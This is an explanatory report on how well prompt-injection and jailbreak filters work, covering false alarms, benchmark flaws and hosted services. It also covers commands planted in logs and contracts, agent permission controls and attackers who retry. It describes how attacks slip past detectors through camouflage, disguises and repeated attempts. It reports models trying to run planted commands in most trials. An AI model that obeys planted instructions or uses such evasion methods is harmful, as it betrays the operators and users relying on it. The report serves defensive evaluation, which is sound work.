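A company that moved from Platform 2 to Platform 3 would catch 16 more attacks and block almost 125,000 more harmless requests. If its staff spent 30 seconds on each flagged request, they would need about 58 hours to review Platform 2's flags and 1,100 to review Platform 3's. Platform 2's false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.6% to about 0.09% for half of the requests it flags to be attacks.

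The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- One request in 1,000 is an attack. This figure is only an illustration. If one in 100 were an attack, 60% of Platform 2's flags would be real.
- Customers' harmless requests resemble the test's mixture of code, mathematics and other prompts.
- Attackers send known jailbreaks once each. Someone who keeps trying has more chances to get through.
- Customers use the strictest settings. Looser ones would probably reduce both the catches and the false alarms.

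Platform 1's false alarm rate is also very uncertain, because it comes from a single blocked prompt among 1,000 harmless ones. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.003% to 0.56%. In a million requests, that would mean roughly 25 to more than 5,500 false alarms, so real attacks could make up anywhere from 9% to 95% of the flagged prompts. To measure such a low rate properly, a company needs tens of thousands of harmless examples, and its own past messages are the most useful source.

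### Trigger words

Some false alarms come from single words. "Ignore" is common in prompt attacks, so a detector can learn to treat it as evidence of an attack and flag a programmer who asks whether she can ignore a warning in her code.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test for this problem called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in ordinary prompts, then picked out those that ranked much higher in attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed the irrelevant ones. The same model then wrote harmless sentences using the remaining words, and the researchers checked the sentences. The test has 339 prompts, a third with one of these words, a third with two and a third with three.

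Four openly released detectors, including the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, each wrongly flagged more than 40% of these prompts, none of which was an attack. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 did much better on the trigger words, but Li and Liu found that they missed too many real attacks.

Li and Liu also found an easy way to look for the problem. They trained a detector and then gave it every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the detector flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless examples with the flagged words and added them to the training data. The resulting detector averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary prompts and trigger-word prompts, though the researchers were testing their own product.

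Newer filters make this mistake much less often. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives false alarm rates on NotInject for several of them:

| Filter | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Granite Guardian | 1.77% | not compared here | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |

These filters are designed mainly to detect harmful content, which may explain part of the improvement over the four detectors from 2024. But the rise with each added trigger word suggests that the words still affect some of the filters.

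Larger classifiers may be better at interpreting such words in context. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested classifiers on 75 ordinary prompts and 50 harmless prompts containing security terms. Classifiers with at least four billion parameters raised no false alarms, while one with 0.8 billion flagged one of the prompts containing security terms. But with zero errors in 125 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.9%, or almost 29,000 false alarms in the example of a million requests.

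*Omni-UBench* (2026) found that filters that handle images, sound and video are also too sensitive to superficial features of the wording. A customer can check for this by testing the filter on harmless sentences that use words from its own business. The ferry company might try "Can I ignore the boarding time on my old ticket?" and a bank might try "How do I override my spending limit?"

### How much the test data matters

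A filter that does well in one test may do badly in another, and the ranking of filters can also change. For example, Google's open ShieldGemma filter raised no false alarms on the trigger-word prompts in *Safety Reconstructed*. But *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 filters on prompts, models' reasoning and final answers, found that the ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged large amounts of safe text.

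For *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda compared detectors on four datasets in May 2026. They trained most of the detectors on 694 prompts from three public collections. The first dataset contained prompts held back from those collections. The other three came from collections the detectors hadn't seen: harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions, injections mixed with the harmless NotInject prompts, and a conventional injection benchmark.

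The table compares three of the detectors. One only counts words and pairs of words. Another is based on DeBERTa, which is related to the small Microsoft model inside Meta's detector. The third is LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner that the researchers didn't retrain. Each figure is the detection rate at the threshold where the detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts, which makes the comparison fair.

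| Test data | Word counts | DeBERTa | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as the training data | 62% | 94% | 27% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 28% | 52% | 21% |
| Injections and harmless trigger-word prompts | 54% | 60% | 0.3% |
| Conventional injection benchmark | 15% | 29% | 33% |

DeBERTa scores very well on familiar data but catches less than a third of the attacks in the conventional benchmark, and only about 10% when false alarms are limited to 1%. LLM Guard is the best of the three on that benchmark but almost useless on the trigger-word prompts. Its poor result there is unsurprising because it uses one of the four detectors that Li and Liu had already found to overreact to trigger words.

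The word counter had the best overall score on the trigger-word data at the thresholds that Akinrele and Gowda chose in advance. They attribute this to explicit phrases in many of that test's attacks, so the result doesn't show that counting words is a good defence elsewhere. Their training set was also small. When they trained DeBERTa three times on different samples, its detection rate on the trigger-word data had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. These figures are therefore better evidence of how much results can vary than of how hosted filters perform.

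*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a larger study, explains why tests on familiar data make detectors look better than they are. It used 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. He trained classifiers on the internal computations of language models and tested them in two ways. In the usual method, the training and test data include different prompts from the same collections. In the stricter method, he left one whole collection out of training and tested the classifier on it, then repeated this for each of the others.

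Fomin measured the classifiers by the chance that an attack gets a higher score than a harmless prompt. This was 99.6% with the usual method and 91.2% with the stricter one for a classifier built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Errors rose far more on some collections. On a collection of harmless Enron emails, the false alarm rate was about 0.8% when the classifier had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it hadn't, though these rates come from somewhat different samples. A company that adds a detector to its mail system is in the second situation, because the vendor has probably never seen its emails.

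Several of the collections contain only attacks and several contain only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label a prompt correctly just by recognising its source. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source, and it was right 96.6% of the time. He didn't show that this shortcut causes the whole drop, and removing the most suspicious features barely changed the results. Seven standard remedies didn't close the gap.

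Meta reported that Prompt Guard 2 detected 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate on its private English benchmark, but Fomin found that it caught 48.5% of jailbreaks in his collections, with a false alarm rate of 0.4%. The threshold may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. In Fomin's study, a detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts.

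When a developer uses a general language model as a filter, the results depend on how the developer words the instructions. Fomin gave the same Llama model four sets of instructions for spotting planted commands. Its detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

### Tests that name the hosts

Two consultancies have published results for Microsoft, AWS and Google by name, but the results contradict each other. Both sets appeared in blog posts that describe their methods briefly, so they are weaker evidence than a study that others can repeat.

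For the consultancy ML6, Sendín (2026, *Inside AI Guardrails*) tested filters at default or nearly default settings on about 80,000 Dutch prompts. About 37% of the prompts were harmful, and most of those were injections or other attempts to get around a policy. The last column of the table shows the share of flags that would be correct if only one request in 1,000 were an attack.

| Service | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real attacks among flags in the test | Real attacks among flags at one attack in 1,000 |
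|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% | 73.7% | 0.5% |
| Microsoft Content Safety and Prompt Shields | 63.8% | 10.9% | 77.6% | 0.6% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% | 76.3% | 0.5% |
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 0.9% |

A high share of each service's flags in the test were real attacks, mostly because the test contained an unusually high proportion of attacks. If only one message in 1,000 were an attack, more than 99% of each service's flags would be false alarms. The share may be lower for real customers, because Sendín deliberately included ambiguous messages, which are probably rarer in ordinary use.

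Cisco had the best overall score, and Sendín's biography lists collaboration with Cisco. This is a reason to want an independent repeat, though it doesn't show that the test was unfair. The test was in Dutch, which isn't among the eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested Prompt Shields, or the nine in which Google reported testing Model Armor. Sendín points out that the Dutch word for "how" is "hoe", which an English filter may mistake for an insult. His results are therefore useful to a Dutch insurer but are weak evidence of how the services compare in English.

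Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* tested the services at their default settings with a public set of prompts, about a third of them malicious. Bedrock Guardrails caught the largest share of malicious prompts, whereas in Sendín's test it caught the smallest. Microsoft's Content Safety raised no false alarms, compared with a rate of 10.9% in the Dutch test. When Wavestone then used an automated attack tool, all three hosts' filters blocked between 95% and 97% of the tool's prompts.

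Language and the choice of attacks may each explain much of the disagreement. But some of Wavestone's other results suggest a problem with its set-up. Two products marked every prompt as malicious, and LLM Guard marked every prompt as harmless, even though it did fairly well on conventional injections in Akinrele and Gowda's results. A default configuration may not have turned on the relevant checks.

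OpenAI's moderation endpoint has no category for prompt attacks, but researchers sometimes include it in jailbreak tests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that the endpoint flagged 2.2% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 0.6% for Meta's Prompt Guard and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. The paper promotes its own tool, which flagged 1.6%, and the harmless set was adjusted before this comparison.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited how five commercial services handle hate speech, including OpenAI's endpoint and products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It found that they blocked some acceptable text about social groups and missed some hateful text. The Microsoft and Amazon products tested were Azure Content Moderator and Amazon Comprehend, which are separate from the filters the two companies now offer with language models.

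### Why scores go out of date

Wavestone's figures are hard to use because its post is undated and the hosts keep changing their filters. AWS, for example, automatically updates the models behind its guardrails, partly to respond to new attacks. Unit 42's results from early 2025 may therefore apply to models the hosts have since replaced.

An update can raise a filter's test score without making the filter much more effective. JailbreakBench is public, so a vendor can train its filter on the same prompts that testers use. The filter may then block all 123 of Unit 42's jailbreaks and still miss new ones. A company should therefore keep some of its test prompts private.

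An update can also cause new false alarms. Suppose the ferry company sends the filter the same 200 attacks and 2,000 harmless messages every month. If the filter catches 180 of the attacks in May and 178 in June, the detection rate has hardly changed. But if the 22 attacks it missed in June are all different from the 20 it missed in May, the model behind it has probably changed a great deal. The company should compare the verdicts on individual prompts as well as the totals.

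The version and date of a test matter even when the host announces its changes. For example, AWS has offered two tiers of its filters since 2025, so customers can't tell which tier a test measured if it refers only to "Bedrock Guardrails".

### Finding out whether a block was correct

Tests use labeled prompts, but real messages have no labels. When a filter blocks a passenger's message, the ferry company knows the decision and possibly the score, but someone has to read the message to decide whether the filter was right. Missed attacks are harder to find. At Platform 2's rates, if one message in 1,000 is an attack, staff reading unflagged messages at random would find about one missed attack for every 11,000 messages they read.

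Privacy rules may also forbid staff to read the messages. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a paper by three Microsoft employees, describes this problem and a possible way around it. It notes that large AI platforms offer arrangements in which the host keeps no data or limits human review, and that commercial filters often return only a decision. Operators can then count the blocks but can't tell how many were mistakes.

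Their solution is a second model that estimates whether the filter's decision was correct. It receives the message and the decision but needs no information about how the filter works. The researchers trained or prompted the second model with examples from public collections with known answers, then tested it on a collection it hadn't seen. They did this for 13 collections and three openly released filters, which stood in for hosted ones.

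GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples in its prompt gave the best results. The three filters were right 58%, 68% and 69% of the time on average. GPT-5.4's best versions correctly judged whether a filter was right in 84%, 79% and 83% of cases, respectively. The gain was largest for the weakest filter, so a customer with a good filter should expect less from this method.

This success comes partly from getting a second opinion from a stronger model. If GPT-5.4 can tell that a yes-or-no decision is wrong, reversing the decision gives the right answer, so a customer could use GPT-5.4 as the filter in the first place. The usual reason not to is the cost of having it read every message. Faulkner and colleagues also tried smaller models, which did less well but were cheap enough to run on more traffic.

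The smaller models' estimates were too inaccurate to give a customer its true error rate. Even the best were off by about 20 percentage points on average. They were more useful for ranking a filter's decisions from most to least trustworthy. With the best rankings, a company could accept 37.5% to 52% of the decisions, depending on the filter, and send the rest to a slower, more careful check. About 15% of the accepted decisions would be wrong.

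Stricter privacy rules make this much harder. Some companies don't let even another model read the original messages, so Faulkner and colleagues tested a version that receives only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each message, with personal details removed beforehand. If no more than 10% of accepted decisions could be wrong, this version could accept 14.4% of the decisions from one filter and less than 2% of those from the other two.

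## Hidden instructions in documents, logs and tool results

An instruction hidden in a document is an attack only if its author had no right to give it. A detector that receives only the text often lacks the information to determine this.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that an instruction in a website's own interface is usually more trustworthy than one in a customer review. If a shop's checkout page tells visitors to log in first, an agent that buys things has to comply, but it should be suspicious of the same words in a review. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) argue in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* that the user's request matters too. Most filters of this kind, however, judge the untrusted text by itself.

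Suppose the same sentence appears in 1,000 genuine documents and 10 planted by attackers, and a detector sees only the sentence. It has to give all 1,010 copies the same score. Depending on the threshold, it either flags them all, catching the 10 attacks but raising 1,000 false alarms, or passes them all and misses the attacks. More training can change which error it makes, but can't eliminate both.

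### A repair step from a runbook

A runbook is a company's written procedure for fixing faults. Suppose the ferry company's runbook says that when the booking service can't read the passenger database, staff should give the service broader access rights and restart it. If an engineer asks an agent to repair the service and the agent finds this step in the runbook, the agent should follow it.

Suppose an outsider gets the same sentence into the error log, which the agent also reads. If the agent followed it, the agent would give broader access to a service the outsider may be trying to exploit. The table adds three more cases with the same wording.

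| Where the agent reads the step | Who put it there | The engineer's request | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | Operations staff | Repair the service | Follow the step |
| Runbook | Operations staff | Summarise the runbook | Report the step without carrying it out |
| Error log | An outsider | Repair the service | Treat it as an attack |
| Error log | The company's own software, quoting the runbook | Repair the service | Probably follow the step |
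| Runbook | An outsider who gained access to it | Repair the service | Treat it as an attack |

A detector that is given the engineer's request can tell whether the engineer asked for a repair or a summary. Labeling the text as part of a log still doesn't let a detector distinguish a sentence written by the software from one planted by an outsider. If an outsider has altered the runbook, neither the request nor the label helps, because the agent receives exactly the same input as it would if the instruction were genuine. The company then depends on its control over who can edit the runbook.

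### How much the text gives away

Text-only detectors can still be useful, because many attacks contain wording that is rare in genuine documents. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen openly released detectors on tool results from two simulated settings, *AgentDojo* (2024) and τ-bench. In the AgentDojo benchmark, agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat while attackers plant instructions in the data. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls without attacks, to get results that were certain to be harmless, then planted attacks and replayed the calls.

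With each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless results, the best one, from Horizon Labs, caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, without access to the user's request. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% and 57.9%, respectively. These are good results for detectors that, by the argument above, lack essential information. However, all the attacks came from public collections, and many openly addressed the model.

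Other detectors did well only on text that resembled their training data. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on a benchmark whose emails and tables resembled its training examples, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. It also gave the highest possible attack score, 1.00, to a tool's message confirming a password change. Li and Liu's InjecGuard detector returned the same scores as PIGuard.

False alarms do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, because one task may need several tool calls and a single flag can stop it. The second version of a detector from ProtectAI flagged 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo results at its default threshold, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

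The repair step is hard for these detectors to catch because it sounds harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) embedded a harmlessly worded instruction in a document. ProtectAI's detector gave it an average attack score of 0.070 out of 1, and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 gave it 0.005 and 0.003. Coherent, ordinary text around the instruction lowered the ProtectAI score, while neutral filler of the same length raised it. Prompt Guard 2 scored the instruction near zero whatever surrounded it, apparently because it reacts more to harmful content than to the presence of an instruction.

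### Labelling text as third-party

Developers can supply some of the missing information by labelling text from outside sources. Microsoft's document markers label it for Prompt Shields, and Spotlighting labels it for the model.

Liu also ran a small test of labelling with Sheltron, a detector that accepts a label for the source of a text. When Liu labelled tool results as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false alarm rate at the default threshold fell from 85.6% to 4.4% on τ-bench and from 28.6% to 10.6% on AgentDojo. But with false alarms held at 1%, its detection rate fell from 30.3% to 20.1% on AgentDojo and rose only from 92.3% to 95.2% on τ-bench. The label made the default threshold much more usable but did not make the detector reliably better at recognising attacks.

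A label also doesn't indicate whether the third party is allowed to give instructions. The simplest policy is to treat every instruction in third-party text as an attack. A filter that does this can score well on AgentDojo, where third-party text rarely contains instructions the agent needs.

Li and colleagues built the AgentDyn benchmark to expose this weakness. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, managing software projects and everyday errands, and each contains at least one third-party instruction that the agent has to follow. With no attack present, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 32 tasks without a filter, six with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI's detector. Prompt Guard 2 didn't reduce the number below 32, but when attacks were present it cut the share of tasks completed from 55.5% to 20.8%, because the set-up discarded a whole tool result whenever the detector flagged it. With this filter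 in place, 27.2% of the attacks still succeeded.

Spotlighting preserved the agent's usefulness but reduced the attack success rate only from 37.8% to 27.6%. Li and colleagues chose older models for this comparison, partly because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attack wording.

A better approach is to separate instructions that fit the agent's job from those that conflict with it. *AlignSentinel* (2026) sorts text into three classes: instructions that agree with the higher-priority ones, instructions that conflict with them, and text with no instructions. It reports almost no errors in its own tests, but the method relies on the model's internal attention patterns, which customers of a closed hosted model usually can't see.

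### Giving the detector the user's task

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, July 2025) uses an ordinary language model as a guard, instructing it to decide whether a piece of data contains an injected instruction and, if so, to copy it out. A program then finds the copied words in the original text, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The agent continues its task with the remaining text. The guard can also compare the data with the user's task and look for instructions that diverge from it.

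Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo's 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, with GPT-4.1 running the agents. They tried four standard attack wordings and counted a goal as achieved if any of the four worked.

| Guard model | False alarm rate | Injections missed | Attacker's goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.24% | 15.74% | 6.84% |
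| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% |

Deleting only the injected words also helped the agents finish their work. With o4-mini as the guard, they completed 76.35% of users' tasks under attack, up from 64.27% with no defence. In another test, a program searched for new attack wordings against the protected agents. With GPT-4.1 as the guard, the five best wordings achieved 0.34% of the attacker's goals.

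The main experiments vary the guard model and its instructions, but not whether it sees the user's request, so it is unclear how much seeing the request contributes to this success. The instructions mattered for GPT-3.5, which could not interpret the term "prompt injection" correctly. Adding a definition reduced its misses from 60.24% to 15.74%, but increased its false alarms from 0.06% to 11.24%. Model size also mattered, as Alibaba's Qwen3 missed 26.59% of injections with eight billion parameters and almost none with 32 billion.

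Liu's results suggest that including the user's request isn't enough for a small model to detect attacks reliably. Liu tested two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, by giving them the request along with each tool result. At a 1% false alarm rate, they caught 57.4% and 55.3% of the AgentDojo attacks, fewer than the Horizon Labs detector caught without the request. Adding the request to the input of Sheltron, a far smaller model, cut its detection rate on AgentDojo from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its training may not have prepared it for the extra text.

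Liu and colleagues' context-aware detector does use the request successfully. It converts text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measures how each sentence changes the vector for the request and document together. If *φ* is the conversion, *q* the request, *s* the document and *s*₋ⱼ the document without sentence *j*, the detector calculates *φ*(*q*, *s*) − *φ*(*q*, *s*₋ⱼ). It combines this difference with a vector for the sentence alone, and a small classifier decides whether to delete the sentence.

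On AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini running the agent, this method reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 50.0% to 3.5%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 46.7% to 36.7%, compared with 20.0% under PIGuard. These are the developers' own results, but a filter can't succeed on AgentDyn by deleting every instruction. Li and colleagues didn't test PromptArmor on AgentDyn, so its very low false alarm rates may not hold where third-party instructions are often helpful.

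Neither method solves the runbook problem, because the planted step in the log fits the engineer's request for a repair. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies an injection as on-topic if it is meant to cause an unauthorised change to the information or actions involved in the user's task. Some injections leave the agent's sequence of actions unchanged and alter only the details, such as where a payment goes, so a guard that looks for a change of subject would miss them.

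*AgentWatcher* (2026) gives its monitoring model explicit rules about authority. An instruction doesn't count as an injection if the user's task requires it, and the monitor should treat content as benign if it comes from a source the user named. These rules would correctly clear the genuine runbook, but they would also clear one that an outsider had altered.

### Planted commands in cloud logs

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested the large hosts' filters on a version of the runbook problem in April 2026. The benchmark has 42 texts in realistic cloud logs, error reports and software build records. Of these, 32 contain planted commands and 10 are harmless controls. An outsider may not need special access to put text in a log, since programs often record the input that caused an error. As the agents read the texts, Shah sent each tool result to the filters and recorded their verdicts without blocking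 anything.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields flagged one of the 32 attacks, the most blatant one. Google's Model Armor flagged none. ProtectAI's detector, which isn't a hosted filter, flagged one attack and one harmless control. Shah recorded Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails as not inspecting tool results, which agrees with AWS's documentation for guardrails attached to a model call. The Bedrock result therefore doesn't measure detection, and LogJack has no figure for tool results that customers submit to a guardrail separately.

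According to Shah, the filters flag the same texts outside the log format, so the ordinary log entries around an attack must hide it. *Confidently Wrong* found a similar effect in ProtectAI's detector. But LogJack gives no counts for the comparison, and the claim is surprising for attacks that imitate routine repair advice, because little in them would look suspicious even on their own.

The results have several other limits:

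- Shah wrote all the attacks by hand and decided how difficult each one was.
- The sample is small. A filter that really caught 11% of such attacks would still miss 32 in a row about 2.5% of the time, so Model Armor's true rate could be that high. The same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of about 16% for Prompt Shields. Even these limits assume that the texts are a random sample of log attacks, which a hand-written set isn't.
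- LogJack doesn't state which confidence threshold Model Armor used, or whether Prompt Shields received the logs as documents or as user prompts.
- Shah works at Amazon, which competes with the makers of both hosted filters that received scores, but states that the project was independent of that job.

Even so, the two filters together detected one attack in 64 attempts, which is strong evidence that they missed most attacks of this kind in the form Shah tested.

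The models varied far more than the filters. When Shah told them to investigate and fix problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The test system intercepted the commands, so none took effect. With an added instruction not to carry out fixes, Llama's rate fell to 30.0% and the other seven models' rates were below 2%.

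Llama also tried to run dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials with the harmless controls, some of which described repairs that staff had already completed. Better attack detection wouldn't have helped in these trials, because the controls contained no attacks.

Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google's vulnerability reward programme. By Shah's account, Google replied that bypasses of safety guardrails in its AI products are outside the programme's scope, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". This limits what Google pays researchers to report, so outsiders have less incentive to tell Google about such failures, but it doesn't rule out improvements to the filter. Shah also filed a report with Microsoft.

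*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, April 2026) describes prompt-shield, an open-source tool that is unrelated to Microsoft's Prompt Shields despite the similar name. Its results still fit the wider pattern. In a revision from July 2026, the tool's basic pattern-matching version caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect ones.

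### Instructions in legal contracts

The other side in a contract negotiation can use the same legal language to propose terms and to instruct the customer's review software. It is entitled to propose that the supplier "shall" deliver by June, but not to dictate what the software concludes about the contract.

*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, November 2026) tests eleven prompt-attack detectors on contracts. The researchers work for Ivo AI, which reviews contracts with language models. All eleven detectors have openly released weights and can run on a laptop, and none is a hosted filter. The only hosted systems in the study were two general-purpose Claude models, which the researchers instructed to act as detectors.

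The main test used nine attack templates that tell an automated reviewer what to conclude, what to leave out or which clause to cite. Heimann and colleagues inserted each into 60 contracts from a public collection of 510 and 60 from Ivo's own collection of 683. They also inserted two harmless texts: an ordinary clause about notices and a request that any AI reviewer include the contract's date.

Heimann and colleagues compared the detectors by paired AUC. Ordinary AUC, which Fomin used, is the area under a curve of detection rate against false alarm rate. It equals the chance that an attack scores higher than a harmless text. Paired AUC compares each altered contract only with its own original. A value of 1 means that the attack always raised the score, and 0.5 is no better than chance. They chose this measure because the scores depended heavily on the contract, which explained up to 97%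 of the variation for some detectors.

A high paired AUC doesn't guarantee a usable filter. Suppose an attack raises one contract's score from 0.70 to 0.75 and another's from 0.10 to 0.20. The paired AUC is a perfect 1, but a threshold low enough to catch the attack on the second contract would also flag the clean version of the first.

The table gives results for some of the detectors on the public contracts. If a detector responds to the attack rather than to any change in the text, its paired AUC should be much higher for attacks than for harmless insertions.

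| Detector | Unaltered contracts flagged | Paired AUC, attacks | Paired AUC, harmless insertions | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Labs | 11.8% | 0.888 | 0.729 | 31.5% |
| PIGuard | 12.0% | 0.795 | 0.546 | 31.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.2% | 0.656 | 0.525 | 23.9% |
| ProtectAI, second version | 42.6% | 0.519 | 0.500 | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 0.969 | 0.708 | not measured |
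| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 1.000 | 0.692 | not measured |

The Horizon Labs detector, which did best on agents' tool results, also led the specialised detectors here, but it caught less than a third of the attacks at a tolerable false alarm rate. The researchers report the best specialised detector's paired AUC on Ivo's contracts as 0.814 in their discussion but 0.898 in their table. Both figures are below the two Claude models' scores. Five simple text patterns caught 22.2% of the attacks and flagged none of the public contracts, and no specialised detector beat them on both measures.

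Contract length explains part of the false alarm problem. Most of the detectors check a contract in pieces of 512 tokens and flag the whole contract if they flag any piece. The median contract has 13 pieces. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of pieces, independently of each other, it would flag 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%, of harmless contracts of that length.

The study also offers some independent support for Shah's claim about camouflage. The first version of ProtectAI's detector flagged three of four blunt commands when it received them alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. But most detectors missed the majority of attacks written in the style of a contract clause even without a surrounding contract, so camouflage can't explain those misses.

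Opus 4.8 distinguished the attacks from the harmless request for a date, even though it saw only an excerpt from the contract. Haiku 4.5 flagged that request about 80% of the time. Heimann and colleagues got most of the benefit of Opus at less than a sixth of the cost by having Haiku read everything and Opus check only what Haiku flagged. On Ivo's contracts, this combination caught 90% of the attacks with no false alarms.

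These results qualify the argument about authority. In contract review, the document always comes from the same kind of author and serves the same purpose, so a developer can explain once, in the detector's instructions, which instructions to the reader are legitimate in a contract. No single rule would cover everything read by an agent that handles runbooks, email and web pages.

### Controls on what an agent can do

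A hidden instruction that gets past a filter does damage only if the agent can act on it. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, allowed an outsider to send an email that made the assistant leak internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that no customers were affected. AWS calls its prompt-attack filters essential for agents but warns customers not to rely on prompts and guardrails alone.

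The most dependable control is to give the agent fewer permissions. As Shah notes, an agent that can only read logs and list resources can't change access rights or run an outsider's code, whatever it reads. The ferry company's agent could still recommend the planted step as the repair, but an engineer would have to carry it out.

Permissions are harder to set for an agent with varied work. In *AgentDojo*, a defence that has the model choose its tools before it reads any outside text cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o completed only five of 60 tasks with the same method, because it ruled out tools whose purpose became clear only later. A stricter system called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent starts, stopped every attack on AgentDyn but completed no tasks. Such restrictions suit jobs with predictable steps, like paying a named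 bill, much better than open-ended ones.

Human approval leaves the agent more freedom. Shah recommends that a person confirm every command that would change a company's systems. Like a text-only detector, a person who sees only the command will struggle to judge it, because "Broaden the booking service's access" looks equally reasonable whether it comes from a runbook or a log. The person therefore also needs to see where the command came from. Approval also works only if requests are rare enough for people to read them. Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, and instructed them not to ask so that the tests could finish. A busy company may be tempted to give its agents the same instruction.

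A program can reduce the number of approvals by checking each proposed action before it runs. Shah suggests allowing read commands automatically, sending changes to a person for approval, and blocking commands that alter access rights or run arbitrary code. Such a check doesn't need to recognise the attack, and an agent's possible actions are far easier to list than the ways of asking for them. Shah reports that checks on proposed commands caught some attacks that the input filters missed, but gives no rate.

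The check has to cover the details of an action as well as its type. An agent allowed to pay invoices may make a normal payment to the wrong account, so the program should check the account against the company's supplier list. For repairs, the ferry company could keep a list of approved procedures and let the agent request one by number. Text in a log could still prompt the agent to request the wrong repair, but it couldn't add a procedure to the list.

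## Attackers who retry and adapt

Most published detection rates, including Unit 42's 53% to 93% for three cloud hosts, come from fixed test sets. Testers gather these attacks in advance and send them to a filter unchanged, usually once each. The resulting rates don't measure how well a filter stops an adaptive attacker, who can keep trying and change the attack in response to what the filter blocks.

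### What a detection rate leaves open

A detection rate applies only to the set of attacks used to measure it, and it can be far lower on another set even if no attacker is adapting. The three open filters that Faulkner and colleagues tested missed 46% to 59% of attacks and harmful texts on average.

Attackers can write prompts that aren't in any test set. They also learn from each attempt, because a blocked request normally returns an error or a prepared message. Once they find a wording that the filter misses, they can keep using it. A filter that flags 99% of a test set might therefore stop almost none of an adaptive attacker's later requests.

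Adaptive attackers have defeated most of the detectors tested in published studies. Mozilla.ai's *Azure Prompt Shields Guardrail Usage* warns that hosted injection detectors have known gaps against such attackers, and advises developers not to treat Microsoft's detector as a complete defence.

It is unclear what share of the people who misuse models have little skill or patience. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports attempts that range from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, but doesn't give the share of each. If most attackers are unskilled or impatient, defenders of filters can argue that a filter which stops them is worth having. That argument weakens if a skilled attacker publishes a wording that works, because anyone can then copy it until the host updates the filter.

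Filters can also make a successful attack less useful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when they asked plainly, but only 49% when they used one disguise meant to evade filters and 32.3% when they used another. An attacker who needs a disguise may therefore get past the filter and receive a wrong answer. But the gap between the two disguises worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

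### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose a filter has a 92% chance of blocking each attempt, which is about the rate the two stricter platforms achieved on Unit 42's jailbreaks. If attempts are independent, the filter blocks ten in a row with probability 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%, so at least one gets through about 57% of the time. In general, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − *dⁿ*, where *d* is the detection rate.

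| Detection rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 8% | 57% | 99.98% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
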